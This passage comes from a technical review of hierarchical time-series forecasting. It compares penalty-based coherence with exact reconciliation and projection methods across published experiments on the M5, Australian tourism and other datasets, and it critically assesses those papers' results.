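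The reduction in error depends heavily on the children's noises being independent. If the noises of any two children have correlation $\rho$, the parent's noise variance is $\sigma^2[\rho + (1-\rho)/L]$. With 100 children and a correlation of only 0.1, the error falls by a factor of about 9 instead of 100. The forecaster also needs to know $\beta$ and the right patterns. Paria and colleagues use the lasso to select the patterns from a larger collection, under conditions that make the correct choice likely.

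The gain in the theorem comes from the assumption that the child series are similar. All the series have the same predictors, so separate least-squares fits already add up, and additivity contributes nothing to the gain. The paper nonetheless presents the theorem as a justification for modelling the hierarchical constraints.

The theorem also leaves out the autoregressive part of their forecasting model. The full model adds the shared, time-varying autoregression to a weighted sum of common patterns, which a neural network learns. Each series has its own weights on the patterns, and a penalty pulls them towards those of the series above it. Paria and colleagues test the model on the M5 sales data, using a hierarchy of about 3,000 product series and forecasting seven days ahead. The table gives the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of actual sales:

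| Model | Total sales | Individual products | Average over four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.048 | 0.279 | 0.113 |
| Without the similarity penalty | 0.054 | 0.279 | 0.116 |
| Shared autoregression only | 0.050 | 0.288 | 0.122 |
| One recurrent neural network for all series | 0.059 | 0.282 | 0.127 |

The shared autoregression has a lower average error than the recurrent network, although its forecast is linear in each series' past. Adding the similarity penalty reduces the average error by a further 3%. The improvement is mainly at the top of the hierarchy, where the error falls by 11%, and there is none for the products. The theorem predicts a gain for the children, so the benefit in this experiment probably has another source, such as more coherent forecasts of the totals.

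In forecasts of Australian tourism up to four months ahead, the full model has an average error of 0.186, compared with 0.199 for the best competitor and 0.211 for the recurrent network. The improvement is again largest at the top level, the country as a whole, where the error is 0.059, compared with 0.110 for the recurrent network.

### The Australian tourism benchmark

Doumèche and colleagues use the same tourism data to test shared weights in linear models. WeaKL-T uses the loss of WeaKL-BU plus the penalty on the distance between the bottom-level weights. Every method forecasts all 415 series one month ahead, using 24 monthly lags.

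Doumèche and colleagues tune the penalty weights and the error weights in $\Lambda$ with the earlier 60/20/20 split. They then refit the best candidate on the first 80% of the data and test it on the last 20%. Trying 1,024 settings for WeaKL-T took about 45 minutes.

The paper reports 216 monthly observations, but the period it gives, January 1998 to December 2016, has 228 months. Paria and colleagues give the length as about 230 months, which agrees with the dates. Either the count is wrong or the experiment left out a year. The test period is 43 months if the data has 216 observations and about 46 if it has 228, so the discrepancy matters little for comparing the methods.

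These are the squared errors in millions, with standard deviations for the sum over all levels:

| Method | Australia | States | Zones | Regions | Purposes | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 5.3 | 2.0 | 1.37 | 1.19 | 1.17 | 11.0 ± 0.7 |
| WeaKL-BU | 4.5 | 1.9 | 1.34 | 1.19 | 1.17 | 10.1 ± 0.6 |
| Separate models for all series | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.42 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 9.2 ± 0.7 |
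| WeaKL-G | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.37 | 1.18 | 1.15 | 9.0 ± 0.7 |
| Orthogonal projection | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 1.18 | 1.17 | 8.9 ± 0.7 |
| MinT | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 1.17 | 8.9 ± 0.5 |
| WeaKL-T | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.27 | 1.15 | 1.12 | 8.3 ± 0.4 |

Across the whole table, only WeaKL-T does better than reconciling the separate forecasts. WeaKL-BU and WeaKL-G do slightly or clearly worse. Doumèche and colleagues state that their estimators beat the competitors in every case, but they compare WeaKL-BU only with bottom-up forecasts and WeaKL-G only with separate models.

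Adding the totals' errors to the bottom-up loss reduces the overall error from 11.0 to 10.1. Adding shared weights then reduces it to 8.3, twice as large a reduction. This suggests that sharing contributes more than additivity, which is plausible given the number of coefficients. If 80% of 216 months are available and the first 24 serve only as lags, each regression estimates 24 weights from about 148 observations. By the earlier formula for new feature values, estimating these weights adds roughly 20% to the noise variance. Fully sharing the weights would reduce the number of coefficients from 7,296 to 24.

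About 1.4 of the 1.8 points gained by sharing come from the national forecast. Besides lowering estimation variance, sharing may help this forecast follow the season more closely. Monthly figures for one region and one purpose of travel are noisy, which hides the seasonal pattern. A separate regression for each series may therefore put too little weight on the same month of the previous year, and the sum of 304 such forecasts would then understate the national seasonal swings. Shared weights also depend on the errors of the national series, where the seasonal pattern is much clearer.

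The experiment doesn't fully separate the two effects. It doesn't test shared weights without the totals in the loss, a single pooled regression (whose forecasts would add up automatically), or separate regressions with an ordinary ridge penalty. Any penalty that reduces the variance of the 24 weights per series might therefore produce some of the gain attributed to sharing.

The lead over MinT is also uncertain. The difference of 0.6 is between 1 and 1.5 times the standard deviation of either method's estimated error. But both methods forecast the same months, so their errors are probably positively correlated, which would reduce the uncertainty in the difference. The standard deviation of the difference would be 0.64 if the estimated errors were uncorrelated and 0.22 if their correlation were 0.9. In the second case, the lead would be statistically convincing.

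A paired test would settle this by resampling both methods' errors for the same months. Doumèche and colleagues describe such a test and apply it to one of their electricity benchmarks, but they don't report one for tourism. A tourism test would have little data, because they resample 12-month blocks to preserve the dependence between neighbouring months, and the test period contains fewer than four separate blocks.

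Sharing helped much less in the tourism experiment of Nugteren and colleagues, where the shared prior reduced the national and regional errors by less than 1%. Their exponential smoothing models have only a few parameters per series, so sharing has less estimation variance to remove than in a regression on 24 lags.

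## Neural networks and boosted trees: penalty or built-in coherence

The WeaKL estimators have a closed-form solution because their forecasts are linear in the coefficients. The forecasts of neural networks and boosted trees are not linear in their parameters, so the forecaster has to minimise the empirical risk iteratively. The forecaster can train either kind of model with the same two hierarchical losses as WeaKL, or build the aggregation constraint into the model so that every forecast satisfies it.

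### Training by gradients

Suppose a network forecasts a total $f_3$ and its parts $f_1$ and $f_2$, and the loss penalises the gap between them:

$$\sum_i (f_i - y_i)^2 + \lambda g^2, \qquad g = f_3 - f_1 - f_2 .$$

The derivatives of this loss with respect to the three forecasts are

$$2(f_3 - y_3) + 2\lambda g, \qquad 2(f_1 - y_1) - 2\lambda g, \qquad 2(f_2 - y_2) - 2\lambda g .$$

Backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, uses the chain rule to turn these three numbers into a derivative for every weight in the network. The constraint changes nothing else, so the penalty works with any differentiable model.

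With forecasts of 105, 60 and 36, true values of 100, 60 and 40, and $\lambda = 1$, the derivatives are 28, −18 and −26. A training step therefore lowers the total and raises both parts, although the first part was already correct. A linear model with a penalty makes the same trade-off. In a network, the series also share weights, so a step that reduces one gap can change the forecasts of unrelated series.

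A large penalty weight slows training. If the three forecasts were free parameters, gradient descent could reach the minimum in one step at $\lambda = 0$. It would need about 5 steps to reduce the error tenfold at $\lambda = 1$ and about 350 at $\lambda = 100$, because the loss is steep in the direction that changes the gap, so the step has to be small. The same bad conditioning causes rounding errors in the closed formula.

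Neural networks also lack two guarantees that linear models have. The first is that imposing a true constraint never increases the error. Its proof compares two closed-form solutions, but two trained networks may stop at different local minima, depending on their random starting weights. The second is that, in a linear model with shared features, a zero gap on enough training observations forces $\theta_3 = \theta_1 + \theta_2$, so the gap is zero everywhere, including on new data. A flexible network can have a zero gap at every training input and still give incoherent forecasts at other inputs.

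Choosing $\lambda$ is expensive too, since each candidate value requires training the network again, preferably from several random starts.

### Counting the errors of totals in a network

Shiratori and colleagues avoid incoherence by forecasting only the bottom-level series and adding the squared errors of the totals to the loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to each bottom-level forecast is that forecast's error plus $\lambda^2$ times the error of every total above it. Suppose a total has two parts, and one forecast is 3 too high while the other is 4 too low. The total is then 1 too low, and with $\lambda = 1$ the added term changes the derivatives from 3 and −4 to 2 and −5.

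The experiments use nine bottom-level series, three intermediate totals and a grand total. One network with 36 hidden units predicts all nine series from their last two values. Three datasets are simulated, with 70 time points for training and 30 for testing. The other three contain quarterly unemployment rates in Japanese prefectures. The table gives the root mean squared error, averaged over the 13 series and 30 random starts:

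| Data | Exponential smoothing | Bottom-up network | Networks with MinT | Totals in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, negative correlation | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Simulated, weak correlation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Simulated, positive correlation | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Tohoku | 1.85 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.70 |
| Chubu | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.35 | 1.27 |
| Kansai | 4.11 | 4.06 | 4.26 | 3.68 |

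The bottom-up network is the same network with $\lambda = 0$, so the comparison isolates the effect of the extra loss term. This term reduces the average error in five of the six datasets, usually by 2% to 6%. MinT is better on the positively correlated data, even though it uses the sample covariance matrix, which Ben Taieb and Koo found inferior to the shrinkage version.

It is less clear why the extra term helps. All nine forecasts are linear in the same 36 hidden units, so by the earlier result on common predictors, the best output weights for a given hidden layer do not depend on $\lambda$. The gain must come from learning a different hidden layer or from the course of training.

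Training is a plausible source of the benefit. Every network uses the same small step size and stops when an iteration improves the loss by less than 0.005%. With the weights chosen for the positively correlated data, an error common to all nine series has a derivative about 20 times as large as in the bottom-up network. The bottom-up network may therefore stop while still undertrained. Shiratori and colleagues present faster convergence as an advantage of their loss, but a larger step size might give the bottom-up network some of the same benefit.

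The unemployment results also need caution. A region's unemployment rate is not the sum of its prefectures' rates, so the hierarchy is artificial. The large gain for Kansai also depends mostly on Osaka. Each prefecture's series has a standard deviation of 1 in the training period, but the errors are between 10 and 12.4 for Osaka and below 3 for every other prefecture. Osaka's series must have changed drastically between training and testing.

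### A loss for boosted trees

Boosting adds small decision trees one at a time, each fitted to reduce the remaining error. Retailers often use boosted trees because they are fast and accurate. *Hierarchical Forecasting at Scale* (Sprangers, Wadman and colleagues, 2023) adapts the loss that includes totals to LightGBM, a popular implementation of boosted trees.

They divide each squared error by the number of levels in the hierarchy and by the number of bottom-level series in the total. For two products and their sum, the derivative for the first product is

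$$\tfrac12 e_1 + \tfrac12\cdot\frac{e_1 + e_2}{2} ,$$

half its own error plus half the average error of the pair. Without this division, the derivatives would grow with the size of the hierarchy. Since most entries of the summing matrix are zero (99.97% in the M5 sales data), sparse matrix routines make the calculation fast enough for millions of products.

LightGBM also uses second derivatives of the loss to set the size of each correction, but it ignores those that involve two different forecasts. Suppose the forecasts of 100 products are all too high by 1, and the hierarchy consists of these products and their total. The first derivative is 1 and the second is 0.505, so the proposed correction is 1.98, nearly twice the error. More levels in the hierarchy make the overshoot worse. A small enough learning rate prevents harm by shrinking every correction.

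Sprangers and colleagues used the M5 dataset to forecast 28 days of sales for 3,049 products in ten stores. The errors below are relative to those of a bottom-up model with squared loss. The Tweedie loss in the second row suits sales data with many zeros.

| Method | RMSE, products | RMSE, total sales | RMSE, all series | MAE, all series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up, squared loss | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
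| Bottom-up, Tweedie loss | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Bottom-up, totals in the loss | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| One model per level | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.35 | 1.02 |
| One model per level, variance-weighted reconciliation | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| One model per level, MinT | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.15 | 0.96 |

All the bottom-up forecasts are exactly coherent. Including the totals' errors in the loss reduces the overall root mean squared error by 13%, but does not improve the forecasts for individual products. In mean absolute error, forecasts trained with this loss are about as accurate as those trained with the Tweedie loss or the reconciled forecasts.

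Reconciliation improved the separate models but could not make up for their poor forecasts of the totals. Stronger base forecasts might change the ranking. Sprangers and colleagues also applied MinT to classical methods, but their results table is inconsistent. Reconciled exponential smoothing has a mean absolute error of 1.63, compared with 2.10 for the new loss, yet its relative error is listed as higher.

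One test replaced the true hierarchy with random groupings of products during training. This raised the overall RMSE by 5% relative to using no hierarchy, whereas the true hierarchy lowered it by 13%. The gain therefore depends on the actual groups, not on averaging errors over arbitrary ones. It comes almost entirely from the third and fourth weeks of the forecast, where the error fell by about 20%, compared with 1% to 2% in the first two weeks. The model forecasts one day ahead and feeds each forecast back in as an input, so errors shared by many products can accumulate.

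Including some true sums in the loss made the forecasts worse. When Sprangers and colleagues also counted errors in weekly, monthly and yearly sums, the RMSE was 33% higher than with no hierarchy. When they counted only those sums over time, it was 19% higher. This agrees with the earlier analysis of weighted errors, where adding a true total to the loss can increase the error if the implied weights are poorly matched to the noise.

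They then tested the loss at bol, a European online retailer that forecasts weekly demand for about 5 million products. Compared with the retailer's Tweedie loss, it reduced RMSE by 1% to 2% and mean absolute error by about 10%. But ordinary squared loss also did well, so most of the gain may be unrelated to the hierarchy. The model also predicts the logarithm of demand, so unless the loss converts the forecasts back before summing them, it measures errors in sums of logarithms rather than in total demand.

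### Penalising the gap between separate networks

Han, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2021), in *Simultaneously Reconciled Quantile Forecasting of Hierarchically Related Time Series*, give each series its own forecast and penalise the gap between a total and its parts. They train the networks for the bottom-level series first, without a penalty. Then they move up the hierarchy, keeping the forecasts $s$ of the sum of the parts fixed. With squared loss, the forecast $f$ of a total minimises

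$$(f-y)^2 + \lambda(f-s)^2 = (1+\lambda)\left(f - \frac{y + \lambda s}{1+\lambda}\right)^2 + \text{a term without } f .$$

The penalty therefore amounts to training the network on a blend of the outcome and the bottom-up forecast. If the outcome is 100, the parts' forecasts sum to 96 and $\lambda = 3$, the network learns to predict 97. This can reduce variance when the bottom-up forecast is good, but it does not use the total to improve the parts' forecasts.

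Han and colleagues prove that their method has a lower penalised loss than any forecast reconciled after training. They argue only that their parameters minimise this loss, so the proof implies nothing about accuracy on new data. They also assume that all the parameters minimise the loss jointly, but their staged training does not achieve this.

The experiments compare four kinds of model, each with and without the penalty. LSTNet combines convolutional and recurrent layers, and N-BEATS is a deep network without either. These are the mean absolute percentage errors at the top level for Australian employment and the M5 data:

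| Model | Employment: no penalty | Employment: MinT | Employment: penalty | M5: no penalty | M5: MinT | M5: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 12.89 | 14.46 | 12.55 | 10.63 | 10.76 | 9.87 |
| Linear autoregression | 17.59 | 18.54 | 17.65 | 11.64 | 11.92 | 11.23 |
| LSTNet | 14.99 | 15.06 | 11.97 | 8.96 | 9.19 | 8.68 |
| N-BEATS | 12.18 | 12.76 | 11.86 | 9.64 | 9.78 | 9.67 |

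The penalty reduces the error in six of the eight cases, by 20% for LSTNet on employment and by 3% to 7% in the other five. This is a fair ablation because only the penalty is removed and all other settings stay the same. MinT with shrinkage makes the top-level forecast worse in every case. However, MinT does not minimise percentage errors, and it estimates its covariance matrix from training errors, which a flexible network can make misleadingly small.

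On simulated data with correctly specified ARIMA models, the ranking reverses and MinT is more accurate than the penalty. The top-level error is 0.45% with MinT and 1.54% with the penalty in a small hierarchy, and 1.28% and 2.16% in a larger one. The penalty's advantage on real data therefore probably depends on base forecasts that violate MinT's assumptions.

The penalty removed between 87% and 98% of the incoherence across four datasets. The remaining incoherence would still be a problem for a user who needs exact sums. Han and colleagues also stress speed, because reconciling the M5 forecasts with MinT took about 17 minutes. That figure must depend heavily on the software, because Wickramasuriya reports that almost 5.5 million series were reconciled in less than ten minutes.

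### Penalties on medians and other quantiles

Han and colleagues usually apply their penalty to median forecasts, although the median of a total does not generally equal the sum of the medians of its parts. In the earlier example of demand at two sites, perfect median forecasts are 0 for each site and 10 for the total, and penalising this gap would make them worse. Han and colleagues recommend using the mean for sparse series, which avoids this problem.

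For the other quantiles, they use the rule that the squared distance between the total's quantile and its mean equals the sum of the parts' squared distances. This rule is exact for independent normal variables. If two such variables have standard deviations of 3 and 4, their 95th percentiles lie 4.9 and 6.6 above their means. Their total has a standard deviation of 5, so its 95th percentile lies 8.2 above its mean, and 4.9² + 6.6² ≈ 8.2².

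The rule fails when the parts share shocks. If their correlation is 0.5, the total's standard deviation is 6.1 and the correct distance is 10.0. An interval that satisfies the rule would contain the outcome about 82% of the time instead of 90%. A penalty on departures from the rule can therefore make intervals too narrow for totals, which shared shocks affect most.

### Two recent transformers

*Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Transformer for Coherent Emergency Department Forecasting* presents HierSTT, which forecasts daily visits to 81 Portuguese hospitals, five regions and the country up to 28 days ahead. Its national forecast is an input to the regional forecasts, and these are inputs to the hospital forecasts. The loss is

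$$(1-\alpha)\,(\text{forecast errors}) + \alpha\,(\text{gaps between levels}) .$$

The average error across the three levels is 7.1% of visits, 32% lower than that of the best deep learning model without a hierarchy. The penalty explains almost none of this improvement. Removing it in an ablation raises the average error from 7.06% (at the chosen weight of $\alpha = 0.3$) to 7.13%, and the standard deviation between training runs is at least 0.2 points. The improvement must come from joint training and from passing forecasts down the hierarchy.

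At this weight the penalty barely improves coherence either, reducing the average gap only from 3.04% to 2.83%. A weight of 0.999 reduces the gap to 0.65% but raises the error for hospitals from 10.8% to 11.9%.

The paper argues that the forecast errors still matter at $\alpha = 0.999$ because they cover 87 series, while the gaps cover only seven constraints. It says each constraint has 12 times the influence of each series, but its formula gives about 12,400 times. The loss also combines forecast errors in rescaled logarithms with gaps in numbers of patients, so the value of $\alpha$ has no meaning outside this dataset.

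The reconciliation baselines are bottom-up, top-down and middle-out versions of simple statistical forecasts, and do not include MinT. HierSTT is also not compared with an orthogonal projection of its own forecasts. The projection would remove the whole gap without increasing the total squared error on any day.

*Improving Coherence in Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting using Structured Temporal Fusion* (Pakhle, 2026) adds a gap penalty to the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a network that combines recurrent layers with attention. The new model also learns a vector for each series' place in the hierarchy. On M5, the competition's scaled error falls from 0.691 to 0.605 and the average gap from 0.121 to 0.045. MinT's forecasts have no gap, but their error is 0.765.

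These results cannot show what the penalty contributes, because Pakhle introduced it together with the learned vectors. The comparison with MinT is also hard to interpret without knowing which base forecasts MinT adjusted. Applying MinT to the original transformer's forecasts would have been more informative.

Two details could make the penalty enforce a false relation. The model takes the median as its point forecast, and many M5 products have a median of zero. It also standardises each series separately, so the penalty is correct only if it converts the forecasts back to sales before summing them.

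### Projection inside the network

A network can satisfy the constraint exactly if its last step projects the raw outputs $z$ onto the coherent forecasts. With the orthogonal projection used in reconciliation, the forecasts are $f = Pz$, where $P = SG$ and $G = (S^\top S)^{-1}S^\top$. The loss is computed from $f$, so if the raw outputs are 105, 60 and 36, it uses 102, 63 and 39. Backpropagation passes through the projection by multiplying the derivatives by $P$. This approach needs no penalty weight, and the forecasts are coherent for new inputs too.

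For point forecasts, this projection layer often does not make the model more flexible. Suppose all the series share the last hidden layer $h$, so that $z = Vh$. The forecasts are then $S(GVh)$, and a network that outputs only the bottom-level series and sums them can represent exactly the same forecasts. The projection can still affect training.

This changes when the projection depends on the inputs. Utkarsh, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints*, propose ProbHardE2E, in which the network predicts a mean and a variance for every series. One version uses the predicted variances to set how much the projection adjusts each series. This is the MinT formula with a learned covariance matrix $W$ that can vary between forecasts. For example, if the network predicts a larger variance for the total on a holiday, more of that day's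 correction is applied to the total.

Projecting a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ gives another normal distribution, with mean $P\mu$ and covariance $P\Sigma P^\top$, so the network can learn from these two quantities directly. An earlier method, HierE2E (Rangapuram et al., 2021), instead draws samples and projects each one. Training with 100 samples per step takes 3.3 to 4.6 times as long as ProbHardE2E, which takes about twice as long as an unconstrained network.

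Utkarsh and colleagues train and evaluate the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score,

$$\mathbb{E}|Y - y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|Y - Y'| ,$$

where $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent draws from the forecast distribution and $y$ is the outcome. For a point forecast, this is the absolute error. The table gives the scores in thousandths for DeepVAR, a recurrent network that forecasts all series jointly, and for methods that add a projection to it:

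| Data | No constraint | Projected after training | HierE2E | ProbHardE2E, orthogonal | ProbHardE2E, variance-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 38.2 | 45.8 | 50.5 | 28.6 | 36.1 |
| Tourism | 92.5 | 100.7 | 103.1 | 82.4 | 98.9 |
| Tourism, large | 158.1 | 176.9 | 161.3 | 156.4 | 155.2 |
| Traffic | 40.0 | 71.0 | 41.8 | 60.6 | 55.0 |
| Wikipedia | 229.4 | 264.7 | 216.5 | 215.8 | 212.1 |

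Orthogonal ProbHardE2E beats the unconstrained network on four datasets, but the difference is clear only for employment and the smaller tourism dataset. On traffic, both versions of ProbHardE2E are much worse than the unconstrained network. HierE2E also uses an orthogonal projection but does far better there, so the projection is unlikely to be the cause. The two methods differ in their loss and in how they represent the distribution.

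On every dataset, both versions beat projection after training, which Utkarsh and colleagues take as evidence for training with the constraint. But projection after training is also worse than the unconstrained network on every dataset, by 78% on traffic. Projection rarely does so much harm by itself, so poorly estimated variances or differences in training probably explain part of the gap. The comparison may therefore overstate the benefit of training with the constraint.

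The table leaves out the classical baselines. One of them, a probabilistic method that uses MinT, scored 77.1 on the smaller tourism dataset, better than every network. On the three other datasets where it was available, at least one version of ProbHardE2E beat it.

Utkarsh and colleagues compare a penalty with a projection in the same network only for differential equations, where the constraint is a conservation law. The penalty halved the violation for heat flow but hardly changed it for two harder equations. The violation was 19.3 with the penalty and 18.9 without it for one of these, and 167 with the penalty and 180 without it for the other.

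But exact constraints did not always improve accuracy. In the hardest problem, which has a sharp moving front, orthogonal projection scored worse (14.1) than the unconstrained network (9.5), while variance-weighted projection scored best (7.5). Orthogonal projection moves every point equally, including those the network already predicts well. Variance-weighted projection concentrates the correction near the front, where the predictions are uncertain.

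### Totals that overlap

Non-negative parts can restrict the totals even if nobody forecasts the parts. Suppose a shop sells three groups of products with sales $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ and reports three overlapping totals:

$$y_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_2 + x_3, \qquad y_3 = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 .$$

Any three numbers satisfy these equations for some $x$, so there is no gap to penalise. But since sales cannot be negative, $y_3$ must be at least as large as $y_1$ and $y_2$, and at most $y_1 + y_2$. With many overlapping totals, there are too many such inequalities to write down. In *ProCAST* (AAAI 2026), Xue, Dong and colleagues drew 500,000 random sets of totals for one real dataset and found that only 931 were possible.

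Their method takes forecasts $\hat y$ from any model, finds the non-negative $x$ that minimises $\lVert\hat y - Sx\rVert^2$, and uses $Sx$ as the adjusted forecasts. Suppose the third series is the sum of the first two, and the forecasts are 50, 40 and 100. The third forecast exceeds the sum of the other two by 10, and the adjusted forecasts are 53.3, 43.3 and 96.7.

As with aggregation constraints, this projection never increases the total squared error. The possible totals form a convex set, so the direction from the forecast $\hat y$ to its nearest possible point $\tilde y$ is never opposed to the direction from $\tilde y$ to the true value $y$. Hence $(y - \tilde y)^\top(\tilde y - \hat y) \ge 0$, and expanding the square gives

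$$\lVert y - \hat y\rVert^2 \ge \lVert y - \tilde y\rVert^2 + \lVert\tilde y - \hat y\rVert^2 .$$

A second version learns the adjustment from recent forecasts and outcomes, much like the regression of Ben Taieb and Koo. Xue and colleagues state that it cannot increase the expected error if the data are stationary, but this guarantee is not valid, unlike the one for the orthogonal version. The proof ignores overfitting by assuming that the matrix that best fits the recent past also has the lowest expected error. It also needs a matrix that leaves a forecast that violates the constraints unchanged, but no such matrix exists because the method's output always satisfies them.

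These projections need only finished forecasts, so they also work with pretrained time-series models, which can forecast new series without further training. Adding a penalty would require retraining such a model.

### When the recorded data do not add up

One argument for using a penalty instead of exact coherence is that recorded data sometimes violate the sums. The experiments above hardly test this argument, because almost all of them compute the totals by adding up the parts. Whether it is right depends on whether the violations are predictable.

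If the recorded total equals the sum of the parts plus a random recording error with mean zero, the means still add up, so exact coherence doesn't bias the point forecasts. But it can make the total's forecast interval too narrow if the interval leaves out the recording error. In the simulation by Nugteren and colleagues with this kind of noise, a penalty was only slightly more accurate than MinT.

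If the data systematically violate the constraint, imposing it causes bias. Suppose the national record includes 5 units that belong to no region, so the correct forecasts are 105 for the nation and 60 and 40 for its two regions. Orthogonal projection moves each forecast by 1.67, adding 8.3 to the total squared error. If the three estimates have independent errors with equal variance, the constraint still helps when that variance is above 8.3, and a moderate penalty does better than either no penalty or an exact constraint. The forecaster can remove the conflict by treating the unassigned units as a third part. The sums then hold exactly, so the model can satisfy them without bias.
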